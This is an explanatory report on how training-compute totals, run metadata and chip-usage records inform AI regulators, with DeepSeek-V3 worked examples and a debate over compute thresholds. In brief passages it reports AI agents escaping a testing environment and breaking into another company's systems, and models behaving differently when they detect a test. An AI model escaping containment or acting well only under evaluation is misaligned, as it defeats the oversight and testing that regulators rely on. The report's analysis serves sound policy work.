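# Training compute, run metadata and chip usage as information for AI regulators

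## What a regulator can learn without seeing the model

A company that trains a large AI model runs data centres full of specialised chips for weeks or months and spends hundreds of millions of dollars. It ordinarily knows how many chips it used, where they were, when training began and ended, and how much computation the chips did in total. In 2023 and 2024, governments in the United States and Europe began to include some of these facts in their rules. A developer can report them on a form without handing over the model or letting anyone test it.

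Here, "regulator" means any public body that can demand information from AI developers. One example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large models under the EU's AI Act.

### How a large model is made

A large model is a neural network, made of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. To train the network, developers show it examples and adjust the weights when it gets something wrong. For most purposes, the finished weights are the model, because someone who copies them can run it.

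The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review for governments, divides AI development into six stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then carry out the first large training run, called pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. During this run, engineers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights.

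Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Most testing also happens at this stage. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so a model may not have a single completion date.

After that, the company combines the model with other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful requests, and deploys it. Its own staff may be the first users, and sometimes the only ones. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know least about these internally used models. If the company releases the model to the public, it may offer access through a website or a programming interface (an API) and keep the weights on its own machines, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers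 then keep monitoring and updating the product, often by fine-tuning the model further without repeating the big training run.

### Measuring the work

In this field, "compute" can mean either computing work or the chips that do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. FLOP per second measures how fast chips perform operations, not how many they perform in total. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, whatever its speed.

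Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. It would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26, the figure in the first American reporting rule. Fifty thousand of them would take eleven weeks, or rather longer in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at top speed throughout. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $70 million. They assumed a newer chip rented at $1.80 an hour, a price they thought optimistic, and left out salaries and earlier experiments.

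US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, set thresholds for both total computation and speed. The threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations. For computing clusters with fast internal networks, it was 10^20 operations per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster with exactly that speed would complete a 10^26-operation training run in under twelve days at full capacity.

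Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers have recently achieved large improvements by letting models compute for longer before answering. Figures for training compute don't include any inference compute.

### Five kinds of information

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list more than thirty things that an outside examiner might ask an AI company for, from press releases to the weights. They sort fairly well into five types, here from the cheapest to the most intrusive:

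1. Compute totals and run metadata: the FLOP count, the length of the run, the number, type and location of the chips, the stages reached so far.
2. The developer's documents and test results, including safety policies, descriptions of the training method, and scores on the company's own tests with an account of how it ran them.
3. Permission to query the model, which means sending it prompts and reading what comes back.
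4. Internal logs and records, such as chip-usage logs, incident reports, approval emails and board minutes.
5. The weights, and with them the means to inspect the activity inside the model as it runs.

The order is rough. Anyone can query a released chatbot for the price of a subscription, while a regulator may need a legal demand to get an unpublished test report. Compute also falls under two types, because a developer can report a total on a form (the first type) or open the logs behind that total (the fourth). Brundage and colleagues' "compute accounting records" include a comparison of the compute a company declared with the compute its systems logged.

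Auditors call access black-box if they can only query the model, and white-box if they can see its weights and internal activity. Grey-box access lies somewhere in between, but definitions vary. For Brundage and colleagues, it includes a partial view into the model, such as its raw output scores. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves the term for usage logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, without the weights or training data. That paper's standard example of a black-box investigator is an external regulator, who needs the company's cooperation for deeper access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines a fourth term, "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and internal test results.

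Much proposed regulation would require only information that is relatively easy to provide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups AI companies' duties into four categories: notify the government before a frontier training run, describe physical security and cybersecurity, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. A company could fulfil all four without giving the government access to the model.

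Under EU law, the AI Office can first request documents and information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an analysis in Lawfare, treats this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the Office cannot tell who is meeting their obligations without reliable facts about what models can do and how developers trained them. If the information is insufficient to judge compliance, Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, without first finding the information insufficient. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to APIs, source code, weights and the machines that host the model, up to every level of access that the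 developer's own employees have, as long as the request suits the aims of the evaluation.

### Five questions

Which information is useful depends on what the regulator is trying to find out. A regulator has to determine which models and companies to watch, when to look, what a model can do, how it behaves, whether the developer's account is true, and whether the developer's security is adequate.

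Which developers a regulator should watch, and when, depends partly on what anyone can know at the time. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it needs the figure for its budget. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. If a company learns after release that a rule applied to it, the rule can hardly require it to have taken special care over its training data. The obvious times for a regulator to look are the start of a large run, the first internal use, a release and a serious incident.

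What a model can do and how it behaves need different tests. A model might be capable of writing working malware and still refuse almost every request to do so. To measure ability, an examiner wants a version with few safeguards, since refusals would hide it. To measure the behaviour the public will encounter, the examiner wants the product with its safeguards on. Brundage and colleagues list the two versions as separate kinds of access. Behaviour is also harder to measure than ability, because Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

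Even when the questions are only about a model's behaviour, the access an auditor needs varies with the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits using small neural networks as auditors. They varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could make and its size.

In one audit, which estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than internal access. In another, the auditor had to detect when a developer passed off the model's answer to a different input as the real one, and internal access was decisive. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, and extra queries and a larger auditing network helped modestly. The first two audits used small classifiers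 that the researchers had trained themselves, so the ranking may not hold for a frontier model. Still, the best kind of access probably depends on what the auditor is testing.

A regulator also needs to know whether the developer is being honest. Checking a claim that a company has made, such as a compute figure, is easier than establishing that the company has left nothing out, such as a training run it never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call the second task the completeness problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no regime with an independent technical means of doing either for training compute.

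Other kinds of outside checks can also be limited. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public. Security belongs with honesty because assessing either requires similar evidence. Prompting a model will not reveal whether a thief could copy its weights, so a regulator needs documents, logs, and probably a visit to find out.

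### Information that changes a decision

A fact is useful to a regulator if it changes what the regulator does. A question is therefore useful to ask if at least one plausible answer would change the regulator's plan.

Not everything a regulator learns from a developer changes what the regulator does. Suppose a regulator has one testing team and has booked it for September, when a developer expects to release its next model. In May the developer reports that pre-training is over and that its own engineers will start using the model in June, so the regulator moves the tests forward to June. Now suppose the developer corrects its reported training compute from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are above the legal threshold, so the same duties apply and the testers run the same tests.

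The correction could still matter to someone else, such as an inspector who holds the cloud provider's records. If those records match the first figure, the inspector has a reason to call the company. The usefulness of information depends on the decision at hand, which is why Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to prioritise directly actionable information and to plan in advance how they will analyse disclosures and use them in decisions.

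### Compute as a trigger and compute as an answer

A law can use training compute to determine which models or companies it covers, and it can require developers to disclose how much they used.

A trigger of this kind is a threshold, which Bommasani and colleagues define as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity faces more scrutiny. According to Heim and Koessler, a lawmaker setting a threshold decides which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which measurable quantity identifies those models, the value at which concern begins, and what to require above it. Compute is one candidate for the quantity. Others include a company's headcount, a model's test score, and its number of users.

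The AI Act uses compute both as a trigger for heavier duties and as information that developers must document. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and heavier duties follow. *Annex XI*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. This requirement applies to models above and below the 10^25 threshold, with an exemption for some open-source ones. Developers keep this documentation and supply it to the AI Office "upon request", according to the text of Article 53 reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, rather than reporting it routinely.

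Executive Order 14110 used training compute mainly to determine which developers had to report. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about its current and planned development work, describe how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of adversarial safety tests. Most of the required information, as Heim and Koessler summarize it, was about things other than compute.

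Errors in a compute figure matter differently when it triggers a rule than when it is reported to a regulator. For a trigger, precision matters only near the threshold. A developer at 5 × 10^26 operations can underestimate its compute by half and still be covered by a 10^26 rule. But if companies apply the trigger themselves, they may conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that this can happen on a wide scale. When compute is a reported item, the regulator already knows which company it is overseeing, and an error misleads it about that company.

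Objections to using training compute as a trigger for regulation may not apply to using it as information. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that existing compute thresholds miss a whole class of highly capable deployments because they all count training and none attaches a duty to inference. A regulator could accept that argument in full, choose a different trigger, and still ask developers for their training totals.

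## How a training-compute total is calculated

Developers can estimate a model's training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how heavily they were used. Either way, they have to decide which of the company's computing jobs count toward the model's total.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a good worked example because the company published unusually full details of the model's training in December 2024.

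### Counting from the model

For a language model of the usual design, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. D counts a token again each time the model sees it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example in which a developer ran the same 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion.

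The 6 is the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model processes the token to produce a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the network to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at twice as many operations as the forward pass, because at each layer the computer has to trace the error to both the layer's parameters and its inputs.

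DeepSeek-V3 needs one adjustment. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many sub-networks of which only a few work on any given token. According to DeepSeek (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them on each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The idle parameters cost no arithmetic, so P is 37 billion:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

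Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and far above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The model actually used about a third of the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, and a reader could miss that its formula is only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token.

The figure of 3.3 × 10^24 is slightly low. The formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to the text around it, which is a small share of the total in large models. The 37 billion parameters don't include an extra module that DeepSeek trained to predict more than one token ahead, and the 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training.

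### Counting from the hardware

The other formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that top speed that the run achieved. N times L is just chip-hours expressed in seconds. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

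DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is about 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Its top speed for this kind of arithmetic is the same as the H100's, which the European Commission gives as 989 trillion FLOP per second.

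At that speed, without a pause, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The count from the model was 3.3 × 10^24, so utilisation was about 33%. Counting only the pre-training hours, which match the token count better, gives 35%. Chips fall short of their top speed mainly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. DeepSeek found that, without special scheduling, moving data between its machines would have taken about as long as the computation.

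However, 989 trillion is the H800's top speed for numbers stored in 16 bits. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format called FP8, which in theory doubles the speed. Measured against the 8-bit top speed, the run's utilisation was only 17%.

The choice of format doesn't change how many operations the chips performed. It does change the answer for an outsider who knows the chip-hours and has to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind the research group's database of AI models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Here is what that guess produces for DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours:

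| Number format assumed | Top speed of one chip (FLOP per second) | Utilisation implied by 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Total if the analyst guesses 30–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 33% | 3.0–5.0 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 17% | 6.0–9.9 × 10^24 |

The highest of these figures is three times the count from the model and just below the EU threshold. Neither row matches the training run exactly, because DeepSeek kept some parts of the calculation in more precise formats. An analyst who assumes 8-bit speed should probably assume lower utilisation too, but it's hard to know how much lower without inside information.

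For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it has the details. A developer, however, can measure its own utilisation, and a regulator who receives the inputs to both formulas can check one result against the other. Suppose a company reported DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours together with a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips would have had to run at 150% of their 8-bit top speed, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong. An implied utilisation of 5% would be possible but odd. The chips might have spent much of their time on another job, or the company might have left out some of the training data.

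Inconsistent definitions of an "operation" can cause a twofold error in a compute total. Chips often multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI counts that step as two operations, to match how manufacturers usually state chip speeds, but some sources count it as one.

### Deciding what to count

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says compute thresholds are meant to apply safety measures consistently and objectively. That depends on every company counting the same jobs. What to count mattered less when pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's total, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says it once did. DeepSeek-V3 still fits that pattern, with 96% of its chip-hours in pre-training. But developers have come to rely more on reinforcement learning and on data generated by other models, which are harder to count.

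California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, has a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the online copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, merged models or failed runs.

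The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For the 10^25 threshold, the general rule is to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines give examples of what to include and exclude. For the lower 10^23 threshold, which helps to identify general-purpose models, the count includes only operations that directly update the parameters.

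Before a large run, a company trains many small models to find out what works. The guidelines exclude these runs if their only contribution was what the researchers learned from them. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million chip-hours also excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It is harder to decide what to count when a large run goes wrong halfway and the engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint. The abandoned operations added nothing to the finished model and would probably be excluded under the Commission's general rule, but they would still appear in the company's chip logs. Under SB 53, it isn't clear whether they belong to the "original training run". DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

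Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Under the European Commission's rule, a developer must count the operations used to generate this data, including samples it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the operations used to generate all 100.

Including the compute used to generate training samples can make a big difference to the total. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. If the generating model is the same size as the one in training and the samples are equally long, generating 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on ten takes 60. The total is 260 units, more than four times what a developer would get by counting the training alone.

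Developers often use synthetic data to pass skills from one model to another, which they call distillation. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from the company's R1 models during post-training. Under the EU guidelines, DeepSeek-V3's total would include the compute used to generate the R1 models' answers, if those answers weren't public, but not the compute used to train the R1 models. So a distilled model can have a low total even though much of its ability comes from a model that took a great deal of compute to train. DeepSeek's breakdown of chip-hours has no separate line for generating the R1 answers.

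In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the attempts count or only the updates to the weights. The EU guidelines don't mention the attempts, but the general rule almost certainly covers them, since the model would have nothing to learn from without them. A developer that counted only the updates would miss a quarter of the operations (two of every eight per parameter and token) if it trained on every attempt once, and more if it discarded some. Chips also tend to be idle for more of the time when generating text than when training, so anyone who calculates the total from chip usage needs a separate utilisation figure for this stage.

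The European Commission excludes from the EU total the training of reward models, the networks that score attempts during reinforcement learning, along with safety tests and other purely diagnostic work. It also excludes calculations that chips repeat to save memory. DeepSeek, for example, discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. A company that measured utilisation from all the calculations its chips performed would count these repeats by mistake.

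Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation, but the EU guidelines add together the compute used to train both. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, both below the threshold, would therefore produce a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above it. The guidelines have a reason to count both training runs, since the merged model draws on both, but it may not be more capable than either original model.

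### Changing someone else's model

Many companies modify a model that another company trained. Under the guidelines, the European Commission generally treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 900,000 chip-hours at the pace of DeepSeek's pre-training. DeepSeek's own post-training took 5,000 chip-hours. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach this threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

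If the second company doesn't know the first company's total and can't estimate it, the one-third rule uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 if the original model is in the EU's systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 if it isn't. A company that modified a model like DeepSeek-V3 and couldn't estimate the model's training compute would face a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22, about 33 times lower than if it had known the total. Companies that build on other people's models therefore have a reason to want published totals.

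SB 53 has no such fraction. Its definition of a frontier developer, in AGORA's copy of the law, covers someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. That seems to exclude a company whose own contribution is small, although the counting rule, read alone, could suggest that anyone who slightly fine-tunes a 10^26-operation model inherits the whole total. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

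### How well outsiders can estimate totals

Most of what the public knows about training compute comes from Epoch AI. When a developer publishes a total, Epoch AI records it. Otherwise its researchers use one of the two formulas and fill in what they don't know from similar models. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that it trained its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI had to assume the number format and a utilisation of 30%, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the missing details about number format and chip features could change the estimate by a factor of four.

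If a developer discloses almost nothing, researchers can use a third method, which estimates training compute from a model's test scores. They take models whose training compute they know, plot their test scores against compute, and fit a curve for each test. They then read off how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because the method assumes that relationship. Another weakness for regulators is that the method would overestimate the compute used by a developer that had found a much more efficient way to train.

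Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence grades, based on its most uncertain figure. The true value should lie within the stated range nine times out of ten:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because its estimate rests on second-hand reports of how long training lasted and what hardware was used. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) says that estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, a figure that comes from the speculative grade. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), a longer article written with Ritchie and a third colleague, says "a factor of 30 or more", which is more accurate because one estimate in ten should fall outside its range.

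The newest models usually have no training-compute estimate. Ritchie found in December 2026 that half the models in the Our World in Data chart of training compute had no figure, and that most of these were frontier models. In a separate timeline of leading models, none had a total published by its developer. Almost every leading model from the past year lacked even a rough estimate. Ritchie wants companies to publish the totals, which they already have.

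Even a perfect estimate from Epoch AI might not settle a legal question, because its main figure may not cover everything the law counts. That figure covers pre-training and any pretrained models used as components, with fine-tuning compute recorded in a separate column. SB 53 includes both pre-training and fine-tuning. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, and to aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to AGORA's copy. Outsiders currently can't verify a compute total for most leading models.

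### How large an error matters

DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is a factor of 3 below the EU threshold and a factor of 30 below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so an error would have to exceed those factors to put the model on the wrong side. Using total instead of active parameters would push the estimate over the EU threshold but not California's. If Epoch AI graded an estimate of this size "speculative", an analyst couldn't quite rule out a true total of 10^26.

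The European Commission lets developers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and asks them to document their assumptions. When developers notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold, they give the total to two significant figures. With a 30% error, a model reported at above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could be over the EU threshold, and one reported at up to 1.4 × 10^25 could be under it. SB 53's definition does not include a margin of error.

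Later training may also make a total wrong. The European Commission expects developers to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins and to keep tracking it afterwards, because it treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. A developer might finish pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations, correctly report that it is below California's threshold, and then use another 12% of that amount for reinforcement learning, which would bring the total to just over 10^26. If it counted only the weight updates from reinforcement learning and not the attempts, it could report about 9.8 × 10^25 and conclude that the law didn't apply.

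## What a compute total says about a model's capability

Even an exact compute total is only a count of arithmetic operations. To infer what a model can do from that count, a regulator needs to know how computation relates to ability. Researchers have measured part of this relationship closely, but they know less about how computation relates to the abilities that worry governments.

### From compute to prediction error

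During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token. Engineers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, drop the minus sign, and average the result over a large amount of text. This average is the model's loss. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Some researchers convert loss into perplexity, which for this model would be 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

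A scaling law describes how loss falls as training compute grows. Researchers train a series of models with different amounts of compute, measure each one's loss on text it hasn't seen, and fit a curve through the results. The curve usually has this form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data.

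Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of the error (everything above E) by the same proportion. If α were 0.05, for example, going from 10^24 to 10^25 operations would remove about 11% of the avoidable error. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove about 11% of what was left, but would take ten times as much additional compute. The curve is smooth, so it provides no basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations as the point where danger begins.

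The constants hold only for one way of building and training models. A developer with better data or a better design gets a different curve, and a huge model trained on too little text performs worse than the curve predicts. The fits can also be fragile. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that many are based on fewer than 100 models, and that researchers have had trouble reproducing some of them under slightly different assumptions.

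AI companies nevertheless rely on loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and includes a loss curve from Anthropic, where Jared Kaplan is chief science officer. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's curve and proposed that each company agree not to pass certain levels of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But Kaplan notes that loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve science problems and write code.

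### From prediction error to dangerous abilities

Governments are concerned with a model's risks, but training compute is more directly related to how well the model predicts the next word. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss (the model's prediction error), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

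Capabilities are hard to predict from loss partly because people care about all-or-nothing results. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the whole task 3% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 98% it does so 82% of the time. The model's skill at each step improved gradually, but someone who tested only the finished task would see the ability appear almost suddenly.

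Some abilities improve less predictably with compute than others. Hooker cites research in which coding ability followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities improved erratically. Larger models did worse on a few tasks, although Heim and Koessler add that even larger models recovered on some of them. A regulator can therefore use a scaling law to forecast that the next model will probably predict text better, but not whether it will be the first to give a novice useful help with a pathogen.

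Risk depends on many things besides capability, such as how many people want to misuse the model, how well their targets can defend themselves, and whether the model has been through safety training. In Hooker's example, a compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even though only one has been through safety training.

### The argument over compute as a first filter

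Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits. They defend using compute to choose which models to examine when no one has better information yet.

A developer can estimate total training compute before training starts, so a regulator can require precautions that have to begin early, such as strong security around the weights. A cloud provider can check the total from chip usage without learning the model's design or seeing its training data. Developers have a reason not to cut compute just to avoid a rule, because the same methods with less compute produce a worse model. If the rule were based on test scores, a developer could train a model to fail the test while keeping the underlying ability. Training also costs more as compute rises. A 10^26-operation run costs about ten times as much as a 10^25-operation run, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities.

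Heim and Koessler made a rough comparison of possible metrics. These are some of their ratings:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading it | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Loss | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
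| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

They also rate training compute "high" for outside verification. That rating reflects what cloud providers could verify, but a developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to confirm its compute total.

From the ratings they derive the rule of thumb that regulators should attach cheap, reversible duties to crude metrics and expensive duties to precise ones. Under this rule, a company that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with the practice of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it begins a full ecological risk assessment.

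Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks thresholds are "shortsighted" and likely to fail. Much of the evidence is about small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of openly available models, the best scores for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of the essay for policymakers, adds that thresholds could encourage companies to game them and draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening.

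The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's parameter count doesn't determine its training compute. By the formula in the previous section, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 times as many tokens as a 180-billion-parameter one would have the same compute total. Heim and Koessler instead treat the improvement of small models as ordinary technical progress, which lawmakers can account for by updating the threshold. They argue that, at any one time, a developer still can't use less compute without losing capabilities.

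Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that no released model had reached the American threshold when the essay appeared in July 2024. Heim and Koessler reply that the thresholds are precautionary, since regulators don't know that the largest models are dangerous, but those models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. They also say that most AI rules, including those on present harms such as discrimination and privacy violations, shouldn't depend on compute.

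*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that compute thresholds are a practical way to filter which models need testing. If governments abolished them and relied on dangerous-capability tests alone, every developer would have to test every new model, which large companies could afford but many start-ups couldn't. Developers would also have to run thousands of evaluations on models that nobody expects to be dangerous.

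Hooker's best answer is that as small models improve, more of those that deserve an audit will fall below the compute threshold and never reach the careful tests at the second stage. Whether compute is a good enough filter therefore depends partly on how many dangerous models it misses and how many harmless ones it sends for testing.

### A threshold as a screening test

Doctors judge a screening test by the same two numbers. In an invented example, a regulator is responsible for 100 models, and 10 of them are dangerous, but nobody knows which. A high compute threshold flags 6 of the dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. A lower threshold flags 9 of the dangerous models and 36 harmless ones.

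| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models flagged | 15 | 45 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 6 of 15 (40%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| Dangerous models missed | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Share of models below the threshold that are dangerous | 4 of 85 (4.7%) | 1 of 55 (1.8%) |

If the regulator chose models at random, one in ten would be dangerous, so both thresholds do better than chance. If all the dangerous models are equally harmful, the higher threshold leaves 40% of the total risk unexamined and the lower one leaves 10%.

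Moving from the high threshold to the lower one means examining 30 more models to find 3 more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from missing a dangerous model is more than ten times the burden of examining a model. When the only duty is to send the government a short form, the lower threshold is almost certainly worthwhile. When the duty is months of expert testing, the regulator needs three times as many testers, and the answer is less obvious. This is why Heim and Koessler advise attaching light duties to a crude metric.

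The number of dangerous models a regulator finds also depends on its follow-up tests. If the tests detect only two in three of the dangerous models examined, the regulator finds 4 with the high threshold and 6 with the lower one. A regulator with unreliable tests therefore has to set a lower threshold to find as many dangerous models as a regulator with perfect tests.

Regulators can't fill in this table because nobody has a list of which models are dangerous. But they can study what causes capable models to fall below a compute threshold, and how quickly that happens.

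### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better data is part of it. Estimates of its speed vary widely.

The best-known estimate of efficiency gains comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year, as cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). That paper itself uses a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. It derives this rate from the falling price of running open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so the rate measures training efficiency only indirectly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the same method and estimated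 a factor of about 3.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, gives a higher best guess of 10 a year once post-training is included. The 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and Ho says the guess might change from day to day. The data are thin because developers seldom publish compute totals, benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and some models do better on tests than in real work.

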